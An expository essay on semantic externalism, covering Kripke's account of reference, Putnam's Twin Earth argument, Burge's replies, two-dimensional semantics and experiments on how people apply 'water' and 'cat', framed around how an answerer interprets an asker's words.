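# What an asker's words refer to: semantic externalism, deference to experts, and question-answering AI

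## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Semantic externalism is the view in the philosophy of language that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words refer to. It took its present form in the 1970s, when Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam attacked the older idea that a word refers to whatever fits the description its speaker has in mind. Putnam imagined a planet whose "water" has a different chemistry from ours. Tyler Burge extended the view from words to thoughts, using the example of a patient who misunderstands "arthritis". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, externalism is the more popular position, although David Chalmers, Gabriel Segal and others argue that one kind of mental content depends only on the thinker's body or brain.

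The dispute matters in practice because people ask questions in words they only partly understand, and whoever answers (a doctor, a shopkeeper, or more recently an AI system) has to decide what those words refer to. Usually this takes no thought, but it becomes difficult when the asker understands a word one way, experts use it another way, and neither matches the nature of the thing itself.

Suppose a customer in a jeweller's shop looks at an 18-carat ring and asks, "Is white gold really gold?" Carats measure parts in 24, so the ring is 75 per cent gold by mass, and the rest is other metals. The customer thinks that gold is yellow by definition, so by that standard the answer is no. The jeweller finds the hallmark, a stamp that certifies the gold content, and answers yes because the ring meets the trade's standard. For a chemist, gold is the element with atomic number 79, which means that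 each atom has 79 protons, so the answer is that three quarters of the ring is gold and the rest is not. The three might still give different answers even if they all knew exactly what the ring contains.

On an *asker-based reading*, the answerer interprets a question by the asker's own understanding of its words. An *expert-based reading* goes by the usage of experts, here the jewellery trade. A *world-based reading* goes by the underlying nature of the things people use the word for, here the metal itself. The expert-based and world-based readings can differ, even though chemists are experts too. For a question asked in 1700, an expert-based reading goes by the tests that goldsmiths then used, whereas a world-based reading goes by the metal's atomic number, which nobody knew at the time.

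### Reference and the description theory

The *reference* of a word is what it picks out in the world. A name such as "Napoleon" picks out one man. A general term such as "gold" is true of many things, and the set of all of them is its *extension*, which includes gold that nobody has dug up yet. Two terms can have the same extension but different meanings. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, repeats the stock example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are true of the same animals. In these terms, the customer has asked whether the ring belongs to the extension of "gold".

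According to the *description theory*, a word or name refers to whatever fits the description its speaker associates with it. *Naming and Necessity* (Kripke 1980), based on lectures Kripke gave in January 1970, traces the theory to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, for whom an ordinary name is a description in disguise. Frege saw that speakers may attach different descriptions to the same name. One person may think of Aristotle as Plato's disciple and the teacher of Alexander the Great, while another thinks of him as Alexander's teacher from Stagira. Frege thought this tolerable in everyday language so long as both descriptions fit the same man. In 1958, John Searle loosened the theory by proposing that a speaker associates a cluster of descriptions with a name, and that the name refers to whatever satisfies enough of them, so any single description may turn out to be false.

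The theory lasted because it explains a good deal, as Kripke concedes. Nobody now alive can point to Napoleon, yet we talk about him, and the natural explanation is that we know something true of him alone. The theory also explains how an identity statement can be informative. Astronomers discovered that Hesperus, seen in the evening, is Phosphorus, seen in the morning. If each name abbreviates a description, they discovered that one planet fits both descriptions. The theory also makes sense of the question whether Aristotle existed, by treating it as the question whether anybody did the things we credit to him.

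This view leads to the asker-based reading, because if the description in a speaker's head fixes the reference, an answerer should find out what the asker believes and look for whatever fits it. Kripke points out that, on this view, a person whose beliefs about Walter Scott are more nearly true of Salvador Dalí has been talking about Dalí. For the ring, the relevant description is one that Immanuel Kant endorsed. He gave "Gold is a yellow metal" as an example of a judgement he could make by analysing his concept of gold, without further experience. A customer with Kant's concept is in effect asking whether white gold is yellow, so the answer should be no.

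### Ignorance, error and the chain of use

Kripke's objection from ignorance is that speakers often know too little for the description theory to work. A man in the street who is asked who Richard Feynman is may say that he's a physicist or something. That is also true of Murray Gell-Mann and thousands of others, so on the description theory the man's use of "Feynman" should pick out nobody in particular. Yet if he says that Feynman was born in New York, he is talking about Feynman, not Gell-Mann. Holton (2005), a handout for a philosophy course, calls this the argument from paucity of information.

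The objection from error concerns speakers whose description fits exactly one person, but the wrong one. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks us to imagine that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the description theory, people who say "Gödel" would then be referring to Schmidt, since he fits the description. Kripke judges that they would be referring to Gödel and believing something false about him.

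A defender may offer a more cautious description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke replies that this is circular. People attribute the proof to Gödel by saying "Gödel proved it". If everyone who says so means by "Gödel" only the man to whom everyone attributes the proof, then nobody has attributed the proof to any particular man. Something else must first connect the name to a man.

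More recent work challenges the judgement itself. According to Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in this story to refer to Schmidt. They later concluded, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that intuitions about cases are not enough to select the correct theory of reference. The Gödel story is only one of Kripke's arguments, and the problem about Feynman doesn't depend on it. But the finding is still a problem for anyone who has to answer questions, because it suggests that two askers might use the same name in the same circumstances and disagree about whom they had asked about.

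Kripke replaces the description theory with what he calls a better picture. Someone first names a thing in a "baptism", by pointing to it or describing it. Other people learn the name from the first users and pass it on, forming a chain. A speaker later in the chain refers to the thing originally named, even if he knows next to nothing about it. At each link, the person who learns the name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark breaks the chain and starts a new one.

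A name's reference depends on the chain that actually exists, even if the speaker misremembers it. A man who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator still refers to the orator, even if he later comes to think that he got the name from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Kripke does not claim to have given a full theory. A chain of some sort may lead from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably do not refer to the saint, so there must be further conditions, which Kripke does not state.

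He extends the picture from names to words for kinds of thing, with gold as his main example. Suppose that gold is really blue and that an optical illusion in the air around gold mines had deceived everybody. Kripke thinks the newspapers would announce that gold has turned out to be blue, not that gold does not exist. Conversely, iron pyrites has the look by which people first identified gold, yet we call it fool's gold and deny that it is gold. On this view, yellowness helps people recognise the stuff called gold, but it can mislead them. The customer has a false belief about gold but has still asked about gold.

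Kripke supports this with the notion of a *rigid designator*, an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Nixon" is rigid. "The President of the United States in 1970" isn't, because Hubert Humphrey might have won the election, and then the phrase would have picked out Humphrey. Kripke treats "gold" much as he treats a name. Had the mountains that contain gold contained pyrites instead, they would have held some other substance that looked like gold, even if the people living there had called it "gold". So if gold is in fact the element with atomic number 79, nothing else could have been gold. (It is still possible that chemists have got the number wrong. Kripke's point concerns what gold could have been, given what it is.)

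This is a strong argument for a world-based reading of "gold", but it only partly answers the customer's question. It establishes which atoms in the ring are gold, but not how much gold a ring needs to count as gold. The jewellery trade set that threshold for its own purposes. Chemistry can't supply one, because the periodic table doesn't distinguish a gold ring with something added from a lump of mixed metal.

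### Three questions that people run together

It helps here to keep apart what a word refers to, what makes it refer to that, and what the asker wants to know.

The description theory and Kripke's picture are rival accounts of what makes a word refer, but they often agree about what it refers to. As far as anyone knows, Gödel did prove his theorem, so "Gödel" refers to Gödel on both accounts. The accounts give different answers only in cases like the invented story about Schmidt. A name's meaning is different from the way its reference is determined, and Kripke charged Frege with using the word "sense" for both. For example, suppose somebody fixes the reference of "one metre" as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. That doesn't make "one metre" mean "the length of that stick", since we can truly say that if someone had heated the stick just beforehand, it would have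 been longer than a metre.

What the asker wants to know is a separate matter from what her words refer to. Putnam remarks that most people care whether a "gold" wedding ring is really gold or only looks like it. A customer who fears a fake is reassured when the jeweller says yes. Another customer plans to sell the ring for its metal and needs to know that it is 75 per cent gold. A third hoped for a ring to match her grandmother's yellow one. All three may ask the same question, and "gold" may refer to the same metal each time, so even a good theory of reference would not let the jeweller work out which of these things a customer wants to know.

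### Semantic reference and speaker's reference

A speaker's words can refer to one thing when the speaker means to talk about another. Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, calls what an expression stands for in the shared language its *semantic reference*, and what the speaker has in mind in using it the *speaker's reference*. In his example, two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other replies that he is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" still stands for Jones, since neither speaker has renamed anybody, but in another sense both were talking about Smith.

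The distinction between speaker's reference and semantic reference applies to general terms as well as names. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a neighbour who admires "that deerhound" when the dog in the yard is a wolfhound. She refers to the wolfhound with a word that stands for another breed. But Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and the Gricean Project*, argues that the use Kripke wanted to make of the distinction does not justify the claim that there are two sorts of reference. Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, proposes a further category for the object that publicly available cues indicate the speaker has in mind. An answerer has reason to take Smit's proposal seriously, because it has only those cues for working out what the speaker means.

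Suppose a bystander who knows both men hears the question about Jones. If he says that Jones is at the dentist, he answers according to the semantic reference of the name but confuses the asker. If he says "Raking the leaves," he tells the asker what the man in view is doing but leaves him with a false belief about Jones. The bystander would do best to say that the man is Smith and that he is raking the leaves.

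The white gold case is harder, because any mistake the customer makes is about the word itself. Kripke supplies a rough test: speakers who have mistaken Smith for Jones withdraw what they said when they learn the facts. Some customers, told that the ring contains the same metal as a yellow one, will likewise say that they were wrong to think all gold was yellow. They were deferring to other people's use of the word, so an asker-based reading would have misrepresented their question. But another customer may reply that he doesn't care what chemists call it, and that if it isn't yellow it isn't gold to him. Kripke allows that a speaker can privately resolve to mean by a word whatever fits his own description, and the word then refers to exactly that when he uses it. The asker-based reading is correct for this customer, but he asks his question in the same words as the customers who defer.

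This causes little trouble when the asker and answerer know roughly the same things. Two customers who both think that gold is yellow can discuss the ring without choosing between readings, because neither knows enough to tell the readings apart. The jeweller does have to choose, and a metallurgist would have to choose more often, because the more an answerer knows about gold, the more ways the asker's description may fail to fit it. The asker will find it hard to notice this choice. A customer who hears a plain "yes" cannot tell whether the jeweller meant the trade's standard or the element, and may go home believing that the ring is pure gold.

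## Water on Twin Earth: reference fixed by the nature of the stuff

Kripke argued that people can be wrong about what gold looks like and still refer to gold. Putnam went further, arguing that two people could be alike in everything they believe and feel yet refer to different things by the same word. If he is right, an answerer who knew everything in an asker's head might still not know what she had asked about.

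### The two assumptions

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam finds two assumptions behind nearly all earlier theories of meaning. One is that to know a word's meaning is to be in a certain psychological state. The other is that meaning determines extension, so two words with the same meaning must be true of the same things. "Meaning" here is what philosophers call a term's *intension*, roughly the concept a speaker associates with it.

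Putnam calls a psychological state *narrow* if a person could be in it whatever else existed. A man's jealousy of his neighbour isn't narrow, because he can't have it unless the neighbour exists. But he could feel just the same about a rival he had only imagined, and that feeling is a narrow state. Putnam thinks traditional philosophers had narrow states in mind when they discussed what it is to know a meaning.

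Put together, the assumptions have a consequence that is easy to miss:

1. Suppose that two speakers are in exactly the same narrow psychological state.
2. If knowing a meaning is a narrow state, they attach the same meaning to "water".
3. If meaning determines extension, "water" is true of the same things for both of them.

On these assumptions, two speakers in the same psychological state must refer to the same things. A single pair who referred to different things would show that at least one of the assumptions is false. Frege had tried to keep meanings out of the mind by treating them as abstract objects that many people can grasp. Putnam points out that this makes no difference here, because each person still grasps a meaning in his own head, and the meaning he grasps would still settle the extension.

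### A planet with a different liquid

Putnam then describes such a pair. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where people speak what sounds like English and nearly everything is as it is here. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" has the same meaning in both places. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ. Visitors from Twin Earth would likewise report that on Earth it means H2O. Neither group would think the other planet's speakers were mistaken, since each planet's word is true of its own liquid.

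This isn't yet a counterexample, because somebody who knows that water is H2O is in a different psychological state from somebody who knows that "water" is XYZ. Putnam therefore moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth had the same beliefs about their respective liquids, and may even have had the same feelings and inner monologue. Yet according to Putnam, Oscar's word "water" was true only of H2O, as it is for English speakers today, while his counterpart's was true only of XYZ. Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", since the two men were in the same psychological state but their words had different extensions.

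In 1750, experts couldn't have told water from XYZ either. Putnam estimates that chemists on the two planets would have needed about fifty more years to find the difference. If somebody had asked then whether a bottle held water, interpreting the word by what experts knew would have added nothing to what Oscar already knew. So if his word excluded XYZ even then, it must have done so because of the liquid in Earth's lakes.

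The story depends on some conditions, several of which *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* spells out. The two liquids must be different kinds of stuff, and the twins must have no opinions about chemical composition. They must also use "water" as a *natural kind term*, a word for a class held together by an underlying nature. If Oscar had meant "any clear drink" by "water", the chemistry would not have mattered.

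### The same liquid as this

An obvious objection is that "water" in 1750 was true of anything clear, tasteless and drinkable, including XYZ, and that chemists later narrowed the word. Putnam answers by considering how someone might teach it. A teacher points to a glass and says, "This is water." She means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass.

Someone who teaches the word "water" by pointing to a glass assumes that it holds the same liquid as most of what people around her call "water". If it turns out to hold gin, she will withdraw the lesson, so one bad sample doesn't change what the word refers to. She also relies on a comparison she can't make herself, because establishing whether two liquids are the same may take any amount of research. In 1750, a person given some XYZ would have wrongly judged it to be the same liquid as the water in Lake Michigan.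 A century later, a chemist could have shown him the mistake. On this account, people learned more about water in that time, but the meaning of the word stayed the same.

Putnam uses the example of Archimedes to answer the complaint that it is high-handed to judge people's words by a chemistry they had never heard of. He imagines a piece of metal that passes every ancient test for gold but isn't gold by ours. The metal would have differed from gold in some other way, perhaps by separating into two metals when melted or vaporising at an unusual temperature. If we had done the experiments in front of Archimedes, he could have seen that this piece behaved unlike everything else he called gold. Without learning any of our theory, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold. A modern answerer who says it isn't gold would then be holding him to a standard he accepted himself.

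That depends on how Archimedes would have reacted. He might have said that the metal had all the properties that mattered to him. Putnam admits that nobody can be certain about ancient Greek, but he sees no serious doubt about English words today. Researchers have since tested that view by surveying people about "water".

What "same liquid" means for situations that are merely possible is a further matter. Philosophers call a complete way things might have been a *possible world*. Suppose that the teacher's glass holds H2O, but that in some other possible world the same glass holds XYZ. There are two rules she might be laying down:

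- *Shifting rule:* for every world W, a thing in W is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the sample in W.
- *Fixed rule:* for every world W, a thing in W is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

In the world where XYZ fills the glass, XYZ counts as water under the shifting rule but not under the fixed rule, because the actual sample is H2O. Putnam holds that the teacher intends the fixed rule, which makes "water" a rigid designator in Kripke's sense. If water is in fact H2O, nothing else could have been water, just as nothing with a different atomic number could have been gold. In Putnam's terms, it is conceivable that water isn't H2O, since the chemists might be mistaken, but it isn't possible.

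### Four parts of a meaning

The story shows that the two assumptions can't both be true, but it leaves open which one to drop. Putnam keeps the principle that meaning determines extension and gives up the idea that a speaker's psychological state determines what she means. The alternative is to say that "water" has the same meaning on both planets but different extensions. Against this, Putnam supposes that the word on Twin Earth gradually changes its sound and becomes "quaxel". A change of sound isn't a change of meaning, so "water" and "quaxel" would have to mean the same although they name different liquids, which he finds very hard to believe.

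He then proposes that a description of a word's meaning should have at least four parts. *Syntactic markers* give its grammar. "Water", for example, is a mass noun, so we say "some water". *Semantic markers* give the broad category, here a natural kind and a liquid. The *stereotype* is the set of ordinary beliefs about the kind that other people expect a competent speaker to know, such as that water is colourless, transparent, tasteless and thirst-quenching. The last part is the *extension*, which for "water" is H2O, allowing for impurities. The word on Twin Earth has the same grammar, category and stereotype, and differs only in its extension.

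The markers and the stereotype describe what an individual speaker has to know, which doesn't include the extension. A linguist who writes "H2O" for the extension is using the best description he has of the stuff she talks about, without implying that she knows any chemistry.

A stereotype may be false of some or even all members of a kind. English speakers expect one another to know that tigers are striped, and they would say that somebody who didn't know this didn't know what a tiger was. But an albino tiger is still a tiger, and the whole species could lose its stripes. The category "animal" is much harder to give up. To imagine that tigers aren't animals, Putnam has to suppose that they have always been robots controlled from Mars.

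Under Putnam's proposal, someone who speaks English and German may know the words "beech" and "Buche", whose meanings match in all four parts, without realising that they are synonyms. On the older view, anyone who understood both words would see that they meant the same. Putnam accepts this odd consequence, which follows from what he has already said. If part of a word's meaning lies outside the speaker, she can't always tell whether two meanings are the same by thinking about them.

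Separating stereotype from extension is useful to an answerer. When someone asks whether a bottle holds water, the correct answer depends on the extension of "water". The answerer can use the stereotype to predict that an asker who hears "yes" will expect something clear that she can drink. On Earth, the stereotype and the extension usually pick out the same stuff.

### Why "water" is not like "here"

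Putnam summed up his view by saying that "water" has an "unnoticed indexical component". An *indexical* is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. When Oscar and his counterpart both say "I have a headache", each is talking about himself. On Putnam's account, water is whatever is the same liquid as the water around here.

Tyler Burge argues in *Other Bodies* that this comparison is a mistake. A word is indexical if its extension changes with the setting while the language stays the same. "Here" picks out Paris when said in Paris and London when said in London. "Water", as English speakers use it, doesn't change in this way. An English speaker who travels to Twin Earth and calls the liquid in its lakes "water" is wrong. The same sound has another extension in the language of Twin Earth, but if that made a word indexical, every word would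 be indexical, because some community could always use its sound for something else. Burge adds that the phrase "the water around here" contributes nothing to Putnam's explanation, since the water around here is no different from water anywhere else.

*water and water on twin earth and the metaphysics of words* raises the question of whether Putnam's argument and a similar one by Burge rest on assumptions about what words are. The twins may not even share a word, and if their two "waters" are as separate as the "bank" of a river and a "bank" that holds money, it is no surprise that the extensions differ. But Putnam can accept that they are two words. His argument requires the two men to be alike in the head, and even with two words, nothing in their heads would make one man's word refer to H2O and the other's to XYZ.

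Burge presses the point because it bears on what the twins think. Alfred looks at an apple and correctly believes that it is wholesome. If a different apple had been there, one that looked the same but was rotten inside, his belief would have been false. Burge thinks Alfred has the same thought in both situations and merely applies it to different apples. If "water" were indexical, one could likewise say that the twins have the same thought and apply it to different liquids.

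Burge denies this. In his version of the story, scientists on both planets know the chemistry, but a man called Adam and his counterpart haven't heard about it. Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. His counterpart has a different hope, that there is some "twater", a word Burge coins because English has none for the other liquid. When we report Adam's hope, we can't replace "water" with another expression for the same stuff, such as "H2O", because Adam may never have heard of hydrogen. So we use "water" in the report to convey both which stuff Adam has in mind and how he thinks of it. Putnam had called the twins exact duplicates in their thoughts, but on Burge's view their thoughts differ. Mohan Matthen, who reviewed Burge's essays for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, concludes that meanings are in the head after all, although the outside world helps to determine which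 meanings they are.

Water is an awkward example because it makes up most of the human body. Oscar's counterpart must have XYZ in his cells where Oscar has H2O, so the two men can't be exact physical duplicates. A critic could then say that their words differ because their bodies differ. Using a substance that people don't have in them avoids this objection. Putnam himself gives such an example, in which people on Twin Earth make pots and pans from molybdenum and call it "aluminium", and only a metallurgist can tell the two metals apart. A man with neither metal in his body could match his counterpart molecule for molecule and still refer to something else by "aluminium". Burge and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* both fix the argument this way.

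In the aluminium example, however, a metallurgist on either planet could tell the two metals apart at once, so the example doesn't separate what the stuff contributes to reference from what experts contribute. An example about a mineral that nobody swallows, set in an age when nobody could analyse it, would avoid both this problem and the complication that people drink water.

### What the twins share

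Still, the twins have something in common. When they are thirsty, both say "water" and go to the tap. Some philosophers describe what they share as *narrow content*, which depends only on the thinker and not on his surroundings, so an exact duplicate of him must share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Burge among those who find little use for the notion. At the other extreme, Gabriel Segal and some others deny that the Twin Earth cases show that any content depends on surroundings. Philosophers between these positions accept that ordinary content depends on the environment but think that many thoughts also have narrow content.

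Jerry Fodor gave an influential argument for this middle position. People act as they do because of the content of their beliefs and desires. A thing's power to produce effects must lie in the thing itself, because surroundings can influence what a person does only by first changing something in him. Ordinary content doesn't lie wholly in the person, so there must be another kind of content that does, and that kind explains his behaviour. The twins have the same abilities even though Oscar can get water by turning on a tap and his counterpart can't, because abilities have to be compared in the same surroundings. Lifting a hundred kilograms on the Moon doesn't make an astronaut stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. Similarly, the twins would get the same results from the same tap.

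Burge replies that we often classify things by what they do in their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ that pumps waste could be so similar that a surgeon could swap them, and they would still be different kinds of organ. This is a good answer to the claim that psychology must ignore the environment, but it doesn't show that the twins have no content in common. Segal's own argument is also hard for externalists to answer. Chemists in the eighteenth century reasoned carefully about phlogiston, which they believed burning things gave off. There was no such substance, so it can't have contributed to the content of their thoughts. If those thoughts could still guide an experiment, perhaps thoughts about water don't depend on water for their content either.

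Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, accuses Putnam of reading chemistry into people's intentions. Oscar means water, and water is H2O, but it doesn't follow that he means H2O. If both twins mean only the liquid as they experience it, they mean the same thing. Jacquette is right that the inference fails, but Putnam's argument doesn't need it. It needs Oscar to intend "the same liquid as this, whatever it is", which he can do without knowing any chemistry. Whether speakers do intend this is a question of fact. Some may care about the liquid only as it appears to them, just as one customer in the jeweller's shop didn't care what chemists call gold.

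### Two-dimensional semantics

Oscar's "same liquid as this, whatever it is" suggests a more exact account of what the twins share. One such account is *two-dimensional semantics*, whose best-known defenders are Frank Jackson and David Chalmers. On the usual approach, whether a sentence is true depends only on the world it describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* gives the example "Anand is a chess player", which is true but would have been false if Anand had spent his time very differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) explains that two-dimensional theorists assign extensions relative to two worlds.

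We can consider the same possible world either *as actual*, by supposing that things have really been that way all along, or *as counterfactual*, by asking what would have been the case if things had been that way, given how they really are. In the H2O world, the clear liquid in lakes and taps is H2O and there is no XYZ. In the XYZ world, that liquid is XYZ and there is no H2O. Each cell of the table shows what "water" is true of in its column's world if its row's world is actual.

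| World taken as actual | H2O world as counterfactual | XYZ world as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| **H2O world** | H2O | nothing |
| **XYZ world** | nothing | XYZ |

The upper row assumes that the chemists are right, so water is H2O, and a world whose lakes held XYZ would have been a world without water. The lower row assumes that the chemists are wrong and that tomorrow's analysis finds XYZ in every lake and tap. In that case water was XYZ all along, and a world whose lakes held H2O would have had no water.

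The *secondary intension* of "water" is the row for the actual world. Our lakes hold H2O, so this is the upper row, where "water" is true of H2O in the H2O world and of nothing in the XYZ world. The *primary intension* is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the world taken as actual is also the world being described. Along it, "water" is true of H2O in the H2O world and of XYZ in the XYZ world. The teacher's fixed rule gives the row, and the shifting rule gives the diagonal. Putnam treated these rules as competing accounts of the word's meaning, but two-dimensional theorists keep both and use them for different purposes.

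This explains how it can be conceivable but impossible that water isn't H2O. It is impossible if the upper row is the right one, because then nothing but H2O is water in any world. But nobody could tell that without chemistry. As far as people knew in 1750, the lower row might have been the right one.

Twin Earth is a planet in our own universe, not another possible world, so the table needs one adjustment to fit the twins. Chalmers marks a person and a time in each world as its centre, and the rule then concerns the liquid around that person. Oscar and his counterpart share the whole table, but one belongs in the upper row and the other in the lower. Chalmers therefore takes primary intensions to be the narrow content that duplicates share. Oscar's rule is roughly that "water" applies to whatever makes up the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and taps around him. The rule should refer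 to the lakes that were around him when he learned the word, not the ones near him now. Otherwise Burge's traveller would change what she meant by "water" just by landing on Twin Earth.

If speakers have rules like this, an asker-based reading need not be shallow. Suppose someone in 1750 had handed Oscar a bottle from Twin Earth and he had asked whether it held water. His own understanding supplies the rule, and the contents of the bottle and of Earth's lakes determine the answer, which is no. He couldn't have worked this out himself, but an answerer who knew the chemistry would only be applying his rule further than he could. On this question, the asker-based and world-based readings would agree.

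### Do speakers have such a rule?

Externalists object that speakers may have no rule of this kind. Burge remarks that Adam and his counterpart might both lack a clear idea of how a metal such as aluminium looks or feels. If we ask Adam what would count as aluminium in various possible worlds, his only answer may be "whatever people call aluminium". Kripke's charge of circularity applies to that description too. Burge also sees no reason to believe that the meaning of "water" includes any mention of the word "water".

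A two-dimensional theorist can reply that the rule lies in how the speaker would apply the word if somebody told her, in enough detail, what the world was like, even if she couldn't state the rule herself. People who have never tried to define water can still say that if all the lakes turn out to hold XYZ, then water is XYZ. But it isn't clear that such a verdict reveals what the speaker meant before, because she may have made up her mind on the spot. Two neighbours who have never misunderstood each other about water might disagree over a strange enough case, and it would be odd to conclude that they had been following different rules all along. One could fill in the table's four cells the same way whether the speaker had been following a rule or was deciding as she went, so the table doesn't show which she was doing.

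Matthen's review describes a further objection from Burge. Any statement of the rule will use words such as "liquid" and "lake", and if the contents of those words also depend on the speaker's surroundings, a rule stated in them isn't narrow. Chalmers answers that we should consider what the speaker's experience leaves open, even where she misunderstands a word that has a strict definition. Matthen agrees with Burge that "water" can't pick out anything except H2O, but he suspects that the dispute over narrow content will depend on how cognitive scientists explain behaviour, not on intuitions about cases.

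The objection is more serious for a theorist who identifies narrow content with primary intensions, and so needs a verdict for every possible world, than for someone answering a question. The answerer needs a verdict only for the case she is asked about, and if she can't guess how the asker would apply the word, she can often ask him.

### A glass on Twin Earth

Suppose a traveller from Earth in a café on Twin Earth points to a glass of clear liquid and asks, "Is that water?" The waiter says yes. His answer is true in his language, and any chemist on his planet would agree. But the traveller asked in English, where "water" refers to H2O, so the true answer to her question is no. Neither of them notices the misunderstanding, because the two languages sound alike. An expert-based reading would also give the answer no, provided the answerer consulted experts from the community where the traveller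 learned the word.

How much this matters depends on what she wants the liquid for. If she wants to rinse dust off her hands, the waiter's answer is good enough, and Putnam allows that people may sometimes call XYZ "water" when they are using it as water. If she is collecting samples for a laboratory on Earth, relying on the same answer will ruin her work. She should also be careful about drinking it, because Putnam stipulates that XYZ quenches thirst but doesn't say that a body containing H2O could live on it.

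The waiter would do better to tell her that people there call it water, but that it is a different substance from the water on Earth. To say this, he must know where she comes from and how the two liquids differ chemically. In 1750 he could have known where she came from, but nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. He would have said yes, and if Putnam is right, she would have formed a false belief that no chemist could correct for another fifty years.

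## What ordinary speakers count as water: the experiments

Putnam's conclusion about Twin Earth depends on his judgement that English speakers who knew the chemistry would deny that XYZ was water. He expected his readers to agree, and most philosophers did. Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have put such cases to people outside philosophy, whose answers vary much more.

### Tea, salt water and the share of H2O

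If people call a liquid "water" because they believe it is H2O, their beliefs about how much H2O it contains should predict what they call it. An early study, Malt's *Water Is Not H2O* (1994), tested this with liquids that people actually encounter. It asked people to estimate the amount of H2O in liquids called "water" and in liquids that aren't. Its four experiments involved 159 undergraduates. *Water is and is not H2O*, by Tobia, Newman and Knobe, reports that Malt's participants judged tea, which isn't called "water", to be 91 per cent H2O and salt water only 83 per cent.

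*Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* studies Malt's question with both chemists and laypeople. It separates three ways in which H2O might matter: people might call only pure H2O "water", they might use the word for any liquid that is mainly H2O, or the liquids they call "water" might simply contain more H2O than the ones they don't. Malt's two figures count against all three. People call salt water "water" though they believe a sixth of it is something else, and they don't call tea "water" though they believe it is nine-tenths H2O, a larger share than in salt water. Chemists may differ from laypeople here; according to the study's subtitle, the two groups conceive of water differently.

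Malt also had people rate how similar the liquids seemed, and the ratings suggested that a liquid's use, location and source affect whether people call it water. She then asked which sentences about water sounded acceptable. The answers led her to suggest that "water" may have a strict sense tied to H2O and a more general one that covers mixtures with varying amounts of it. This was an early form of the two-senses hypothesis, which later experimenters tested with the Twin Earth case.

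Noam Chomsky has an example that makes a similar point without any estimates. If you fill a cup from the tap and dip a tea bag in it, you have a cup of tea. But if the waterworks had put tea into the reservoir to purify the supply, a cup filled from the tap would hold water, Chomsky thinks, even if a chemist couldn't tell its contents from those of the first cup. A list of visible qualities wouldn't separate the cups either, because they look and taste the same. They differ in where the liquid came from and what somebody meant it for. Chomsky draws a sweeping conclusion from such examples, and Slezak, in *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year-Olds*, quotes him as calling the assumption that words stand in a reference relation to things a trap.

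A defender of Putnam needn't go so far. Putnam allowed for impurities when he gave the extension of "water" as H2O, and he never said how much impurity was too much. Tea is mostly water with something added, and we call it "tea" because that tells the listener more. On this reply, "water" refers to H2O in both of Chomsky's cups, but whether we call the whole cupful "water" depends on how much else is in it and how that got there. We met the same difficulty about where to set the threshold with the white gold ring. The examples therefore bear more on "Is this water?" than on "Is there water in this?", to which the answer is yes for both cups. To test Putnam's judgement directly, an experimenter has to ask about a liquid with no H2O in it, or about a discovery that a whole kind of thing differs from what everybody supposed.

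### Cats that turn out to be robots

Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, gave 28 undergraduates in London short stories about discoveries of that sort. The stories covered seven kinds, including cats, water, gold and lemons, and the students marked statements about each story true or false. In one story, scientists discover that all cats, including your own cat Tibby, are robots controlled from Mars. Kripke and Putnam would expect people to say that Tibby is still a cat and that we had been wrong about what cats are. In another story, a vet finds that Tibby alone is a robot and other cats are mammals. Here Kripke and Putnam would expect people to say that Tibby isn't a cat and never was.

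For each story, the students judged one statement affirming that Tibby was a cat and another denying it. Across all seven kinds, 58 per cent of the paired answers agreed with Kripke and Putnam when all cats were robots, and 46 per cent did when only Tibby was. In both stories, students contradicted themselves in about a third of the pairs by marking both statements true or both false.

In a second experiment, with 37 students and the stories in random order, agreement rose to 76 per cent for discoveries about the whole kind but stayed at 47 per cent for discoveries about one individual. Contradictions fell to 15 and 20 per cent. The experimenters also asked these students whether somebody could consistently give the same verdict on both statements. Most said no, but those who did contradicted themselves as often as the other students.

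Braisby and colleagues conclude that people switch between senses of a word from one statement to the next. "Cat" can mean these animals, whatever they turn out to be, or the furry mammals everyone had in mind. This would explain how a student can accept both statements without feeling conflict.

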